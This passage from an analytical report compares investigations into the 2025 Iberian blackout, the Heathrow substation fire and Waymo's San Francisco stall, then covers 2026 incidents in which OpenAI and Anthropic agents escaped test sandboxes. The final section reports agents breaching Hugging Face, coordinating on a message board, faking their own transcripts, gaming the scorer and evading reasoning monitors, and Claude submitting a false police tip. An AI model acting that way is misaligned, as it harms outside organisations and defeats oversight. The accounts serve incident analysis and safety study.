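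The inertia result doesn't settle the utilities' complaint that Red Eléctrica had too few plants connected that could control voltage, which under the rules of the time meant conventional plants. The panel also didn't entirely clear wind and solar plants, because their fixed ratio made the voltage swings worse and many disconnected too early. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, a German news report, summarized the final report as finding that renewable energy and a lack of automation had both played a role. Cortinas's October 2025 statement was too sweeping given these findings. His later one holds up better, since Spain could have had the same solar farms under different rules. More conventional plants might also have prevented the cascade, which is a reason to keep some of them, not necessarily nuclear ones, connected until other equipment can control voltage.

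### Parliament looks for blame

When the factual report came out, Cortinas said, "We are not a judicial body," and left the question of blame to the Spanish authorities, according to ECO News' *The Iberian blackout was the worst in Europe* (2025). Both houses of the Spanish parliament held hearings.

An inquiry committee in the lower house heard from Red Eléctrica's critics and questioned witnesses about recordings of calls between control rooms. According to the Congreso de los Diputados, one speaker told the committee that companies including Iberdrola, a large utility, had warned Red Eléctrica about oscillations and abnormal voltages in the days before the blackout and again that morning. The speaker's planned questions went beyond what happened at 12:33 to cover communication that day, earlier signs of risk, the restoration of power and the regulator's penalty cases.

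Some members doubted that the recordings would help. At a hearing on 18 May 2026, one called them loose and unconnected and preferred the reports already available, above all the European panel's (Congreso de los Diputados (2026)). The witness that day had already testified twice. Engineers speak frankly in control rooms, and a recorded remark can embarrass a company without explaining how the failure spread. But if the warnings were as specific as the companies claim, they bear on whether Red Eléctrica should have planned the day differently, a question of responsibility that the panel had not addressed.

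### The regulator's cases

The day after the blackout, the CNMC announced that it would take action under its supervisory powers. In May 2025 it promised recommendations for telecoms and rail as well as electricity. Its advisory report of 19 March 2026 also covered gas, motor fuel and broadcasting (CNMC, 2026). The CNMC recommended more digital radio and automatic public alerts, and urged the government to finish a draft regulation on the resilience of phone networks.

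The regulator, the CNMC, was also defending its own record. It maintained that the electricity system already had the rules and tools to guarantee supply when the blackout happened. The next day the European panel, whose members included CNMC staff, concluded that regulation had to adapt.

The CNMC opened penalty proceedings on 17 April 2026 against a first group that included Red Eléctrica and plants belonging to Endesa, Naturgy, Iberdrola, Repsol and the Basque energy agency (Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout*, 2026). A week later it opened 35 more proceedings, 19 of them against Iberdrola and none against Red Eléctrica (Diari Catalunya's *CNMC expands investigations into 2025 blackout with 35 new sanctions*). The total soon reached 56.

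The CNMC (2026) stressed that it was not attributing the blackout to any of the companies in these cases, because the blackout had several causes. Some of the cases concern conduct on other days, which the regulator noticed while investigating the blackout. A company could therefore face a penalty for something that had no effect on 28 April.

Three cases allege very serious breaches, one against Red Eléctrica and two against the operators of nuclear plants (Almaraz and Trillo in one case, Cofrentes in the other). Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations* reports that Foro Nuclear, the industry lobby group, replied that the nuclear cases had nothing to do with the blackout or with safety. The CNMC's caution about causes lends Foro Nuclear's claim some support. Still, the cases make it harder to present nuclear plants simply as the stable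 part of the grid.

In a report of 30 September 2026, the CNMC turned to how Spain restored power. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) describes inspections of nine hydroelectric plants and one distribution company. The CNMC called the recovery "swift and effective", but some power stations in the restart plan were unavailable when Red Eléctrica needed them, and nobody had tested the whole process. The CNMC told Red Eléctrica to monitor these plants more closely and to keep their planned shutdowns from overlapping. The European panel had found that several attempts to restart the grid from within Spain failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia.

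### Penalties and claims by December 2026

The possible fines totaled 558 million euros in June 2026, when the CNMC's president, Cani Fernández, left office with the cases still open (Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC* (2026)). In early December the regulator was preparing to send companies its first proposed fines, all for minor infringements, which carry a maximum of 600,000 euros, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Some cases that began as serious may end up as minor (El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026)).

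In November the CNMC cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for 2025 by 84%. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) attributes the cut to a sharp rise in the use of gas to stabilise the grid and to errors in the company's forecasts. The utilities, by contrast, blame the company for running too few conventional plants on the day of the blackout.

In May 2026 customers of the main energy companies were also demanding compensation with help from a Spanish consumers' organisation, Sur in English reported. Separately, the CNMC set the cost of restoring the grid at 38.7 million euros in August (García-Juez, 2026, *La CNMC más avara fija en 38,7 millones los costes de reposición*).

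The CNMC expects to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). Proceedings for the most serious breaches can last 18 months, so the decision on the grid operator may not come until October 2027, two and a half years after the blackout.

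## Heathrow and Waymo after the power failures of 2025

Five weeks before the Iberian blackout, a fire at an electricity substation in west London closed Heathrow, Europe's largest airport, for most of a day. That December, another substation fire put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped in the road. Neither Heathrow nor Waymo had caused the power failures, but both had to explain why the failures had disrupted their services.

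### The fire at North Hyde

The North Hyde substation has three large transformers that step down power from National Grid's transmission network for SSEN Distribution's local network. At 23:21 on 20 March 2025, one of them failed and caught fire. A spare transformer took over at once and nobody lost power. But the spare shared a circuit with the other working transformer, which stood next to the fire. That transformer's protection system cut off the circuit 28 minutes later, and 71,655 customers lost power. Heathrow lost one of its three supply points.

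The fullest account of the fire is the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that balances supply and demand on Britain's grid. NESO found that moisture had probably got into a bushing, an insulated connector that carries current into the transformer, and caused a short circuit that set the oil alight.

National Grid had evidence of the moisture almost seven years earlier. In July 2018 an oil sample from the same bushing fell into the company's worst category, which its guidance described as a sign of "an imminent fault". Under that guidance the transformer should have stayed out of service until staff replaced the bushing or took other precautions. Staff recorded the reading, but nobody acted on it.

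NESO identified several later chances to notice the problem:

- In December 2020 National Grid issued a clearer procedure for oil sampling, but it did not ask staff to go back over old results.
- It scheduled routine maintenance on the transformer for October 2021, October 2022 and September 2024, and each time the work fell through. The first time, riskier jobs took priority. Then another North Hyde transformer developed a problem, and in 2024 a defect at a neighbouring substation meant that North Hyde had to stay on.
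- Because the maintenance was overdue, staff checked the transformer every three months for heat and radio interference. These checks could have picked up damage from moisture but not the moisture itself. The last ones, in December 2024, raised no concerns.

The fire suppression system at the site was also out of order. National Grid knew this in 2022, and in July 2024 an assessor warned that a transformer fire "would not be suitably suppressed". The company doubts that a working system would have stopped such a violent fire, and NESO could not establish whether it would have helped. But National Grid treated the broken system and the overdue maintenance as separate risks, and had no process for assessing their combined risk to the whole site.

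### Four inquiries into one fire

The House of Commons Transport Committee questioned Heathrow and the network companies on 2 April, 12 days after the closure. The committee's *Heathrow Airport power outage* (2025) describes the session as separate from any formal inquiry. By then Heathrow's board had commissioned a review from Ruth Kelly, a former transport secretary, and the government and Ofgem, the energy regulator, had commissioned one from NESO. Ofgem opened its own investigation in July.

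| Inquiry | Who ordered it | Main subject | Questions about Heathrow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons hearing | Transport Committee | How everyone had handled the shutdown | Its backup supplies and the decision to close | Oral evidence and follow-up letters |
| Kelly Review | Heathrow's board | Heathrow's preparations and response | The same, and who in the company had known the risk | Published 28 May 2025; Heathrow promised to carry out every recommendation |
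| NESO review | Energy secretary and Ofgem | The cause of the fire, the recovery and the protection of essential services | Why losing one supply point closed the airport | 12 recommendations, published 2 July 2025 |
| Ofgem investigation | Ofgem | Whether National Grid broke its legal duties | Outside the case | Still open in March 2026 |

NESO's terms of reference covered both the root cause of the fire and the reason it had closed Heathrow, so the review included a customer from the start. It widened further because investigators asked why each event had happened and then asked the same of each answer. They began with the transformer, moved to the substation and the wider network, and ended with Heathrow's wiring and the government's policy on critical infrastructure. Half of the 12 recommendations concern organisations that depend on electricity. One is that essential sites with several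 supply points should decide how much of their operation must survive the loss of one. *North Hyde Substation Outage Review* (Shanks, 2025), the energy minister's statement to parliament that November, promised a clear plan for carrying out the recommendations.

About 50 people worked on NESO's review. They collected more than 850 pieces of evidence, held about a dozen fact-finding meetings and visited both the substation and the airport. Companies could check the facts about themselves, ask for redactions and respond to criticism before publication. NESO kept the current layout of Heathrow's network in a confidential appendix. It had a conflict of interest because its control room had helped to manage the outage, so it kept the review team apart from that side of the organisation, brought in a panel of outside experts and barred the team from trading shares in National Grid or SSEN's parent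 company.

Ofgem (2025) announced its enforcement investigation on the day NESO published its report, and said it would act on the report's findings. Ofgem's *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc* concerns the condition of the company's equipment at North Hyde. National Grid had given its maintenance records to a review set up to learn lessons, and within hours the review's findings became the starting point for a case against the company. This suggests why a company's lawyers might advise caution about sharing data. In Spain, where the regulator had staff on the European panel, some companies had been slow to share theirs.

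National Grid said it had already begun a full review of its oil sampling, improved its fire risk assessments and started re-testing the substations that serve strategic sites. After an audit by the consultancy DNV, Ofgem (2026) wrote to the company on 9 March and asked it also to track postponed maintenance with performance indicators, review how staff escalate overdue work and explain how it would get bushing oil tested as its own rules require. Two days later Delahunty (2026), the head of National Grid's transmission business, promised quarterly updates, with the first full one in June.

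National Grid also agreed that month to pay £20 million for poor maintenance between 2016 and 2021 at Harker, a substation in Cumbria. The payment is easy to mistake for a penalty over North Hyde because New Power's *NGET agrees substation actions* reported it together with the improvement plan that followed the Heathrow fire.

### Why Heathrow had no faster backup

Each of Heathrow's supply points feeds a different part of the airport. Any two can power all of it, but Heathrow does not normally connect them, because a fault on the public network could then send damaging flows of power through the airport. If a supply point fails, engineers have to move its load to the others by hand, which Heathrow expected to take 10 to 12 hours. The one that failed fed Terminal 2, part of Terminal 4 and some systems that serve the whole airport, such as CCTV and door locks. The runway lights and control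 tower switched to their own backup power. At 01:11 the chief operating officer, Javier Echave, decided to close the airport, and about 1,400 flights were cancelled or diverted.

At the hearing, Heathrow's chief executive, Thomas Woldbye, said the airport had its own backup for systems critical to safety and relied on its suppliers for the rest. He said it had contracts for "resilient power set-ups". Scott Arthur, a Labour member, replied, "Your suppliers are just contractors" (Transport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Arthur added that Heathrow was ultimately responsible for running the airport, and Woldbye agreed.

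A week later the supplier disputed the account of the contract given by Woldbye, Heathrow's chief executive. In its *Follow-up to oral evidence session 2 April 2025* (2025), Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks (SSEN) told the committee that Heathrow was on its standard terms, with no enhanced provisions and no guarantee of uninterrupted power. Woldbye had also said that Heathrow was a "priority one" customer, but SSEN said he had misread a reference to a government emergency code. Heathrow did have spare routes into each supply point, as most large customers do.

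Committee members asked why others had coped with the outage. Three large data centres near the substation kept running on their own generators, and Network Rail switched automatically to a supply from Didcot. Woldbye replied that an airport was far more complex than a data centre, and the two network companies agreed. Data centres are usually new buildings with one main use for power, whereas Heathrow has grown over 75 years and the lost supply alone served 400 buildings. Woldbye said full backup would cost more than £1 billion. He knew of one airport with full backup, Hamad in Qatar, but Heathrow had not studied it.

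Heathrow also can't invest without consulting its airlines, which pay through their charges. Nigel Wicking, who represents them, said Heathrow was already the world's most expensive airport and should have had the backup. That argument is weak on its own, since high charges don't show that anyone had paid for a second power network. Arthur made a better one, suggesting that Heathrow could keep enough capacity to receive flights already close to landing, without trying to run as normal. Woldbye did not rule it out.

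NESO found that Heathrow's own risk register listed possible improvements, including a ring of high-voltage cable that the airport had not fully explored. NESO thought the ring could have shortened the recovery, though it would not have removed the risk of disruption. NESO also saw no evidence that Heathrow had ever rehearsed the sudden loss of one supply point, although the airport had a written plan for this and had practised for other power failures.

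Some backup power did work, but nearly all the emergency power sources connected to the North Hyde supply would have run down before mains power returned, according to *The Kelly Review* (2025) from BCI, the professional body for business continuity. Kelly recommended that Heathrow assess how well its backup power served critical systems. She found no recent proposal for better power supplies that Heathrow had turned down. The pandemic had delayed some upgrades, but Kelly concluded that they would not have prevented the closure, Airport Industry News reported.

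### Whether Heathrow closed for too long

The airlines mostly accepted the initial decision to close Heathrow but objected to how long the closure lasted. Terminal 5 still had power, and Wicking told the committee that it could have taken flights from late morning. This mattered to passengers who had been diverted to European cities, some of whom had no visas to be there. Woldbye answered that having power did not make a terminal safe. Fire surveillance and the automatic shut-offs on the fuel lines had been down, and Heathrow had to test each system before letting people in. Wicking said the fuel company had a manual alternative to the shut-offs.

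The Kelly Review found that closing Heathrow was "the only reasonable decision available", as quoted in Taylor's *Heathrow vindicated over shutdown*. Kelly thought parts of the airport might have opened for limited flights up to a couple of hours sooner, but that most of the cancellations would have happened anyway. Heathrow handled three arrivals and eight departures with passengers that day.

Kelly was a non-executive director of Heathrow when she led the review, which makes it less independent than the Schott review at Optus. Heathrow Reimagined, a campaign group that represents British Airways and Virgin Atlantic among others, said the review allowed the airport "to set and judge by its own standards" (Calder, *Heathrow boss slept until 6.45am on day of power shutdown*). NESO's timeline supports Kelly on one point, since rewiring the airport took about as long as Heathrow's engineers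 had predicted. But NESO's terms of reference excluded wider airport operations, so of the four inquiries, only Heathrow's own made a finding on whether Terminal 5 could have opened earlier, the question the airlines cared about most.

Even so, the review embarrassed the company. Woldbye had told the committee that the right people had been in the right place to make the decisions. Eight weeks later Kelly reported that Woldbye had slept until 6:45 on the morning of the closure, with his phone on silent, and had missed an automatic alert and calls from his deputy. She accepted that this had not affected the decision, because Echave had the authority to close the airport. She recommended a second way of contacting senior staff, which Heathrow had already introduced. Heathrow's *Kelly Review published* (2025) leaves out the missed calls and quotes Woldbye on the company's "well-drilled procedures".

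### What Heathrow and its suppliers had known

Like National Grid, Heathrow had a warning from 2018. In a review of its power supply that year, the airport said it would shut if one substation failed, according to Pashby (2025), in *DfT says Heathrow responsible for power resilience following 2018 warning*. The transport department held that Heathrow was responsible for its own plans. Wicking said he learned of the review only the day before the hearing, and that Heathrow had not shared it with the airlines. He had also raised the resilience of the power supply with Heathrow's managers in the days before the fire, after a cable theft temporarily put out the runway lights. He was worried about theft and had not predicted the fire, but he had asked how the airport would cope without power.

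Kelly found that Heathrow's technical team understood how long an outage would last and which systems it would affect, but that people outside the team knew less. The company rated the loss of a supply point as unlikely because it trusted the public network. That estimate was reasonable, as Britain's transmission system delivers more than 99.999% of the power its customers need. But managers who did not know that an outage would last 10 to 12 hours could not weigh its low probability against the consequences of closing the airport. The committee's guest member, Bill Esterson, pointed out that Heathrow's 2024 annual report did not mention its electrical infrastructure.

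National Grid, SSEN and NESO all knew that North Hyde fed Heathrow, but told the review they had not known that losing it could close the airport. No rule required them to find out. When Esterson asked whether SSEN should be able to see into Heathrow's network, SSEN's operations director, Eliane Algaard, compared this to inspecting the wiring in someone's house. Esterson said the analogy did not apply to strategically important infrastructure. NESO later recommended that critical sites and their network companies work out together how secure each site's supply is.

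### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco (Hoodline, 2025). Traffic lights went dark on major roads, and police directed traffic by hand. Several Waymo cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights blinking while other drivers steered around them. Some had stopped with passengers on board, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reported that at least one city official said the cars had got in the way of emergency vehicles.

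Waymo designed its cars to follow the same rule as human drivers at a dark traffic light, treating it as a four-way stop where drivers take turns to cross. A car can also send a request to Waymo's remote staff to confirm that it is making the safest choice, and many did so that day. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the blackout, that it had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

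In a blackout many cars meet the same problem within minutes, whereas on an ordinary day a few cars ask for help at different times and for unrelated reasons. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive. The queue then grows by two every minute, and after an hour a car that asks for help waits 12 minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction, and holds up the traffic behind it. Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the number of staff or the longest wait, so outsiders can't judge how close staff came to keeping up.

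As the blackout went on, Waymo paused its service in the area and told cars to pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It promised a fleet-wide software update that would tell cars when they were in an area without power, so they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". It also said it would revise its emergency procedures, look for ways to work more closely with the mayor's office and update its training for police and fire crews.

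Waymo's update dealt with the overloaded human check mainly by having cars cross with less human confirmation, which should reduce the number of requests. This may be the right choice, since the cars had handled thousands of dark signals and a stalled car is itself a hazard. But the update applies only to power cuts. Another event that confuses many cars at once, such as an earthquake that blocks roads, could produce the same queue.

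Within days of the blackout, Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly", according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Bilal Mahmood, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, planned an oversight hearing, according to Fintool, a financial research site. These early calls show what people wanted to ask Waymo, but they don't show what any authority later required of the company or of PG&E.

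### Questions for an AI deployer

Waymo both develops and deploys its AI, and its system kept running while the streets around it changed. Most AI deployers are more like Heathrow, because they buy a service from a supplier and may have to carry on without it. If a hospital's AI system for sorting patient messages goes down, an investigator can ask the supplier what failed and ask the hospital why it had no backup. The hospital's answer may depend on a contract that promises less than its managers assume.

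Heathrow and Waymo both used a fallback, but Heathrow's took most of a day and Waymo's could not serve enough cars at once. An AI deployer that lists "staff take over" as its fallback should therefore expect questions about how quickly staff could take over and how much work they could handle.

The comparison has limits. Heathrow is critical national infrastructure and Waymo's cars were blocking public roads, so both attracted attention that a shop with a faulty chatbot would probably not get. The legal consequences at North Hyde also fell on the supplier, because only Ofgem's inquiry, one of four, could end in a penalty, and its case was against National Grid.

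## How OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their own AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Legislators and state attorneys general made demands of OpenAI, but most of the technical record comes from investigations that AI companies ran or commissioned. OpenAI examined its failure and gave outside researchers access. Its competitor Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents and found some.

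### The signs OpenAI missed

According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the trouble began in the spring, when agents in training runs started leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first known message for others | Nothing yet |
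| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | Around this time an internal team saw both the messages and the internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The software service failed under the agents' activity | Responders found signs of a takeover and rebuilt the service |
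| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity tests the day before |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
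| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI's role became public | The company published an admission |

Two groups at OpenAI saw the messages before the break-in, a team in May and the on-call staff on 27 June. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They fixed the weakness the agents had used and restarted the tests two days later. The fix did not address the agents' habit of looking for such weaknesses, and they soon found another.

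The on-call staff's mistake was partly understandable. The tests gave the agents hacking tasks with the usual safeguards switched off, so hostile activity may have looked like part of the exercise. Nokia's engineers made a similar mistake during the 2025 Optus outage, when they attributed a real alert to their own upgrade.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in without OpenAI's help and had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI learned of its own role, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The companies made the connection by comparing records. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the credentials that OpenAI found on 20 July, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

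### OpenAI's report

According to OpenAI's 37-page report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They also used leaked credentials to get into accounts at other companies, one of them identified only as "Organization 1". Until 19 July, they were also breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI said the agents had not affected its customers' data or its products, and it hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

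OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day, explains more about why the agents behaved as they did. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. OpenAI had also let some agents work on a task for far longer than its products allow, and they rarely gave up. The company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but had not switched them on for these tests.

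The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says they "should" have. The difference is slight, but it concerns the question that matters most for blame, and an investigator would probably quote the shorter account.

Neither account explains why the team that saw the messages in May did not alert the people in charge of security, or who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The Australian government's review of the 2023 Optus outage had the opposite gap to OpenAI's report, covering the response but not the technical cause.

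Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the technical report also left out the prompt, the written instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. It included none of the code that Hugging Face had published in its own account on 29 July. But as the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out, OpenAI did not have to publish this much or let anyone else examine its records.

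### Six days for the outside reviewers

The outside investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI research group. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), appeared the same day as OpenAI's. They had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

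Three researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Only one visit was planned, but OpenAI invited them back after they questioned how it had chosen the records, and again after they pointed out gaps. They started with about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and reasoning. By the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the main message board, and had spoken to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

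The review covered seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, what happened and in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they had hidden their actions, how they had worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI added the last question and set the period under review at 26 June to 13 July, although nearly everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later.

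OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30, so the researchers paraphrased other passages. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their results look legitimate. Early reports had said the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test, but according to the review, they already had a way to produce the answers.

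The evidence was also harder to trust because the agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes that the researchers found were small trials, but the researchers could not rule out better ones that they had missed. Outage investigators have often had to work with missing logs, but not with logs that the failed equipment had deliberately altered.

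The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times, as investigators did after the 2003 and 2025 blackouts. The material was also too much for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

### Was the review independent?

The reviewers thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for investigating misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. They praised OpenAI for bringing them in during its own investigation and for giving them more data when they asked.

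Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the scope. The agreed dates excluded the May messages and the attack on OpenAI's systems that continued until 19 July. The terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. The 27 June alert and the 7 July restart fell within the dates, but the review did not cover how OpenAI's staff handled them. The reviewers could therefore describe the agents' actions in great detail without judging the company.

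Critics also doubted that a report is independent if the company under examination can redact it. The reviewers partly answered this by stating at the start that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. If it had, they could at least have told readers. The choice of scope is a more serious problem, because reviewers can't tell readers whether material they never received would have affected their conclusions.

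The reviewers' own goals were a less obvious source of pressure. In a footnote, they wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. The reviewers at Optus and Heathrow, whom the companies had also chosen, may have felt a similar pressure.

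### Anthropic's search through its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began a look-back review, a search of past records for similar incidents. It checked 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three break-ins at three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

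All three incidents took place in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. It said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

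OpenAI's admission prompted this search, which no regulator had requested. Anthropic urged other companies to conduct similar searches. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the following weeks Meta also said its models had broken into real systems during testing. In Australia, by contrast, the Triple Zero Custodian made Optus's competitors explain their procedures.

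Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, from January. The company found it in August while gathering transcripts for a planned outside review by METR, when it came across a set of tests that had also had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Anthropic reported on 9 September that this had turned up nothing else as serious. Anthropic was using one of its own models to look for misconduct by others, which is a reason to have people outside the company check the result.

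Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it had attributed the incidents mostly to the open connection, said that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and contrasted this with OpenAI's case. By September it had concluded that the models had played down strong evidence that they were on the real internet, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When researchers replayed that test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

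Optus's first count of failed emergency calls in 2023 was also far too low, but Anthropic's case is milder because it published its account within a week of finding the incidents, warned that the account might change, and corrected it itself. The episode still shows the risk of giving a cause along with the first facts, particularly one that looks better than a competitor's.

METR set out its conditions for a thorough investigation on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. Its later agreement with Anthropic came closer to meeting those conditions than the OpenAI terms did.

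| What METR asked for | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the models involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, not the research model behind most of the attack | Under discussion in July |
| Complete records | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board | Wide access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
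| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident from its tests of Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model had taken unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report.

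### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

By October Anthropic was also reporting less serious incidents, including some from ordinary staff use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
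- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on which pages Claude could open.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company said the practical effects were minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

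One of them, the Philadelphia Police Department, made a statement. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, writing that it might have seen someone near the scene. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or make purchases, but not to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

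The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", though the gap between the tip and the notice was 81 days.

If Anthropic did not find the tip until the autumn, it needed to monitor its tests better, but if it found the tip earlier and waited until its report was ready, it needed a deadline for telling those affected. In July it had told the victims of the break-ins within three days of identifying them. The tip may have seemed less urgent because it did far less harm, but the police were responsible for the site and for the families whose cases were on it.

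### What each company changed

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly withdrew the test, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model that had done most of the damage. It later paused some training of its newest models, partly in response to the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cites, as a reason for the pause, early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities.

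The changes OpenAI announced on 26 August address the failures in the chronology fairly directly. Chain-of-thought monitors now cover training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June, on-call staff let a test continue after an alert. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can approve a restart.

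OpenAI says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is probably true, but the company had improved them using what it learned from the same incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle a different one. Anthropic found in its tests that one kind of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was a simulation.

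In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing to train their most advanced models. It included guidelines for investigating misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in industries such as nuclear power.

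OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training now runs without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. This would have saved little time in July, because staff were slow to realise that they needed to give the order. The automatic stop is more relevant, since it does not depend on staff recognising what an alert means.

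Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and added a filter that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier security work had neglected tests, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic had moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that effort began in the spring, so it was not a response to the break-ins.

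Outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to new practices:

- run tests without internet access by default, and check this before each one;
- have the model try to escape first, under close supervision;
- make sure that the task has a solution;
- state which systems are off limits, as an instruction and not as a description of the environment;
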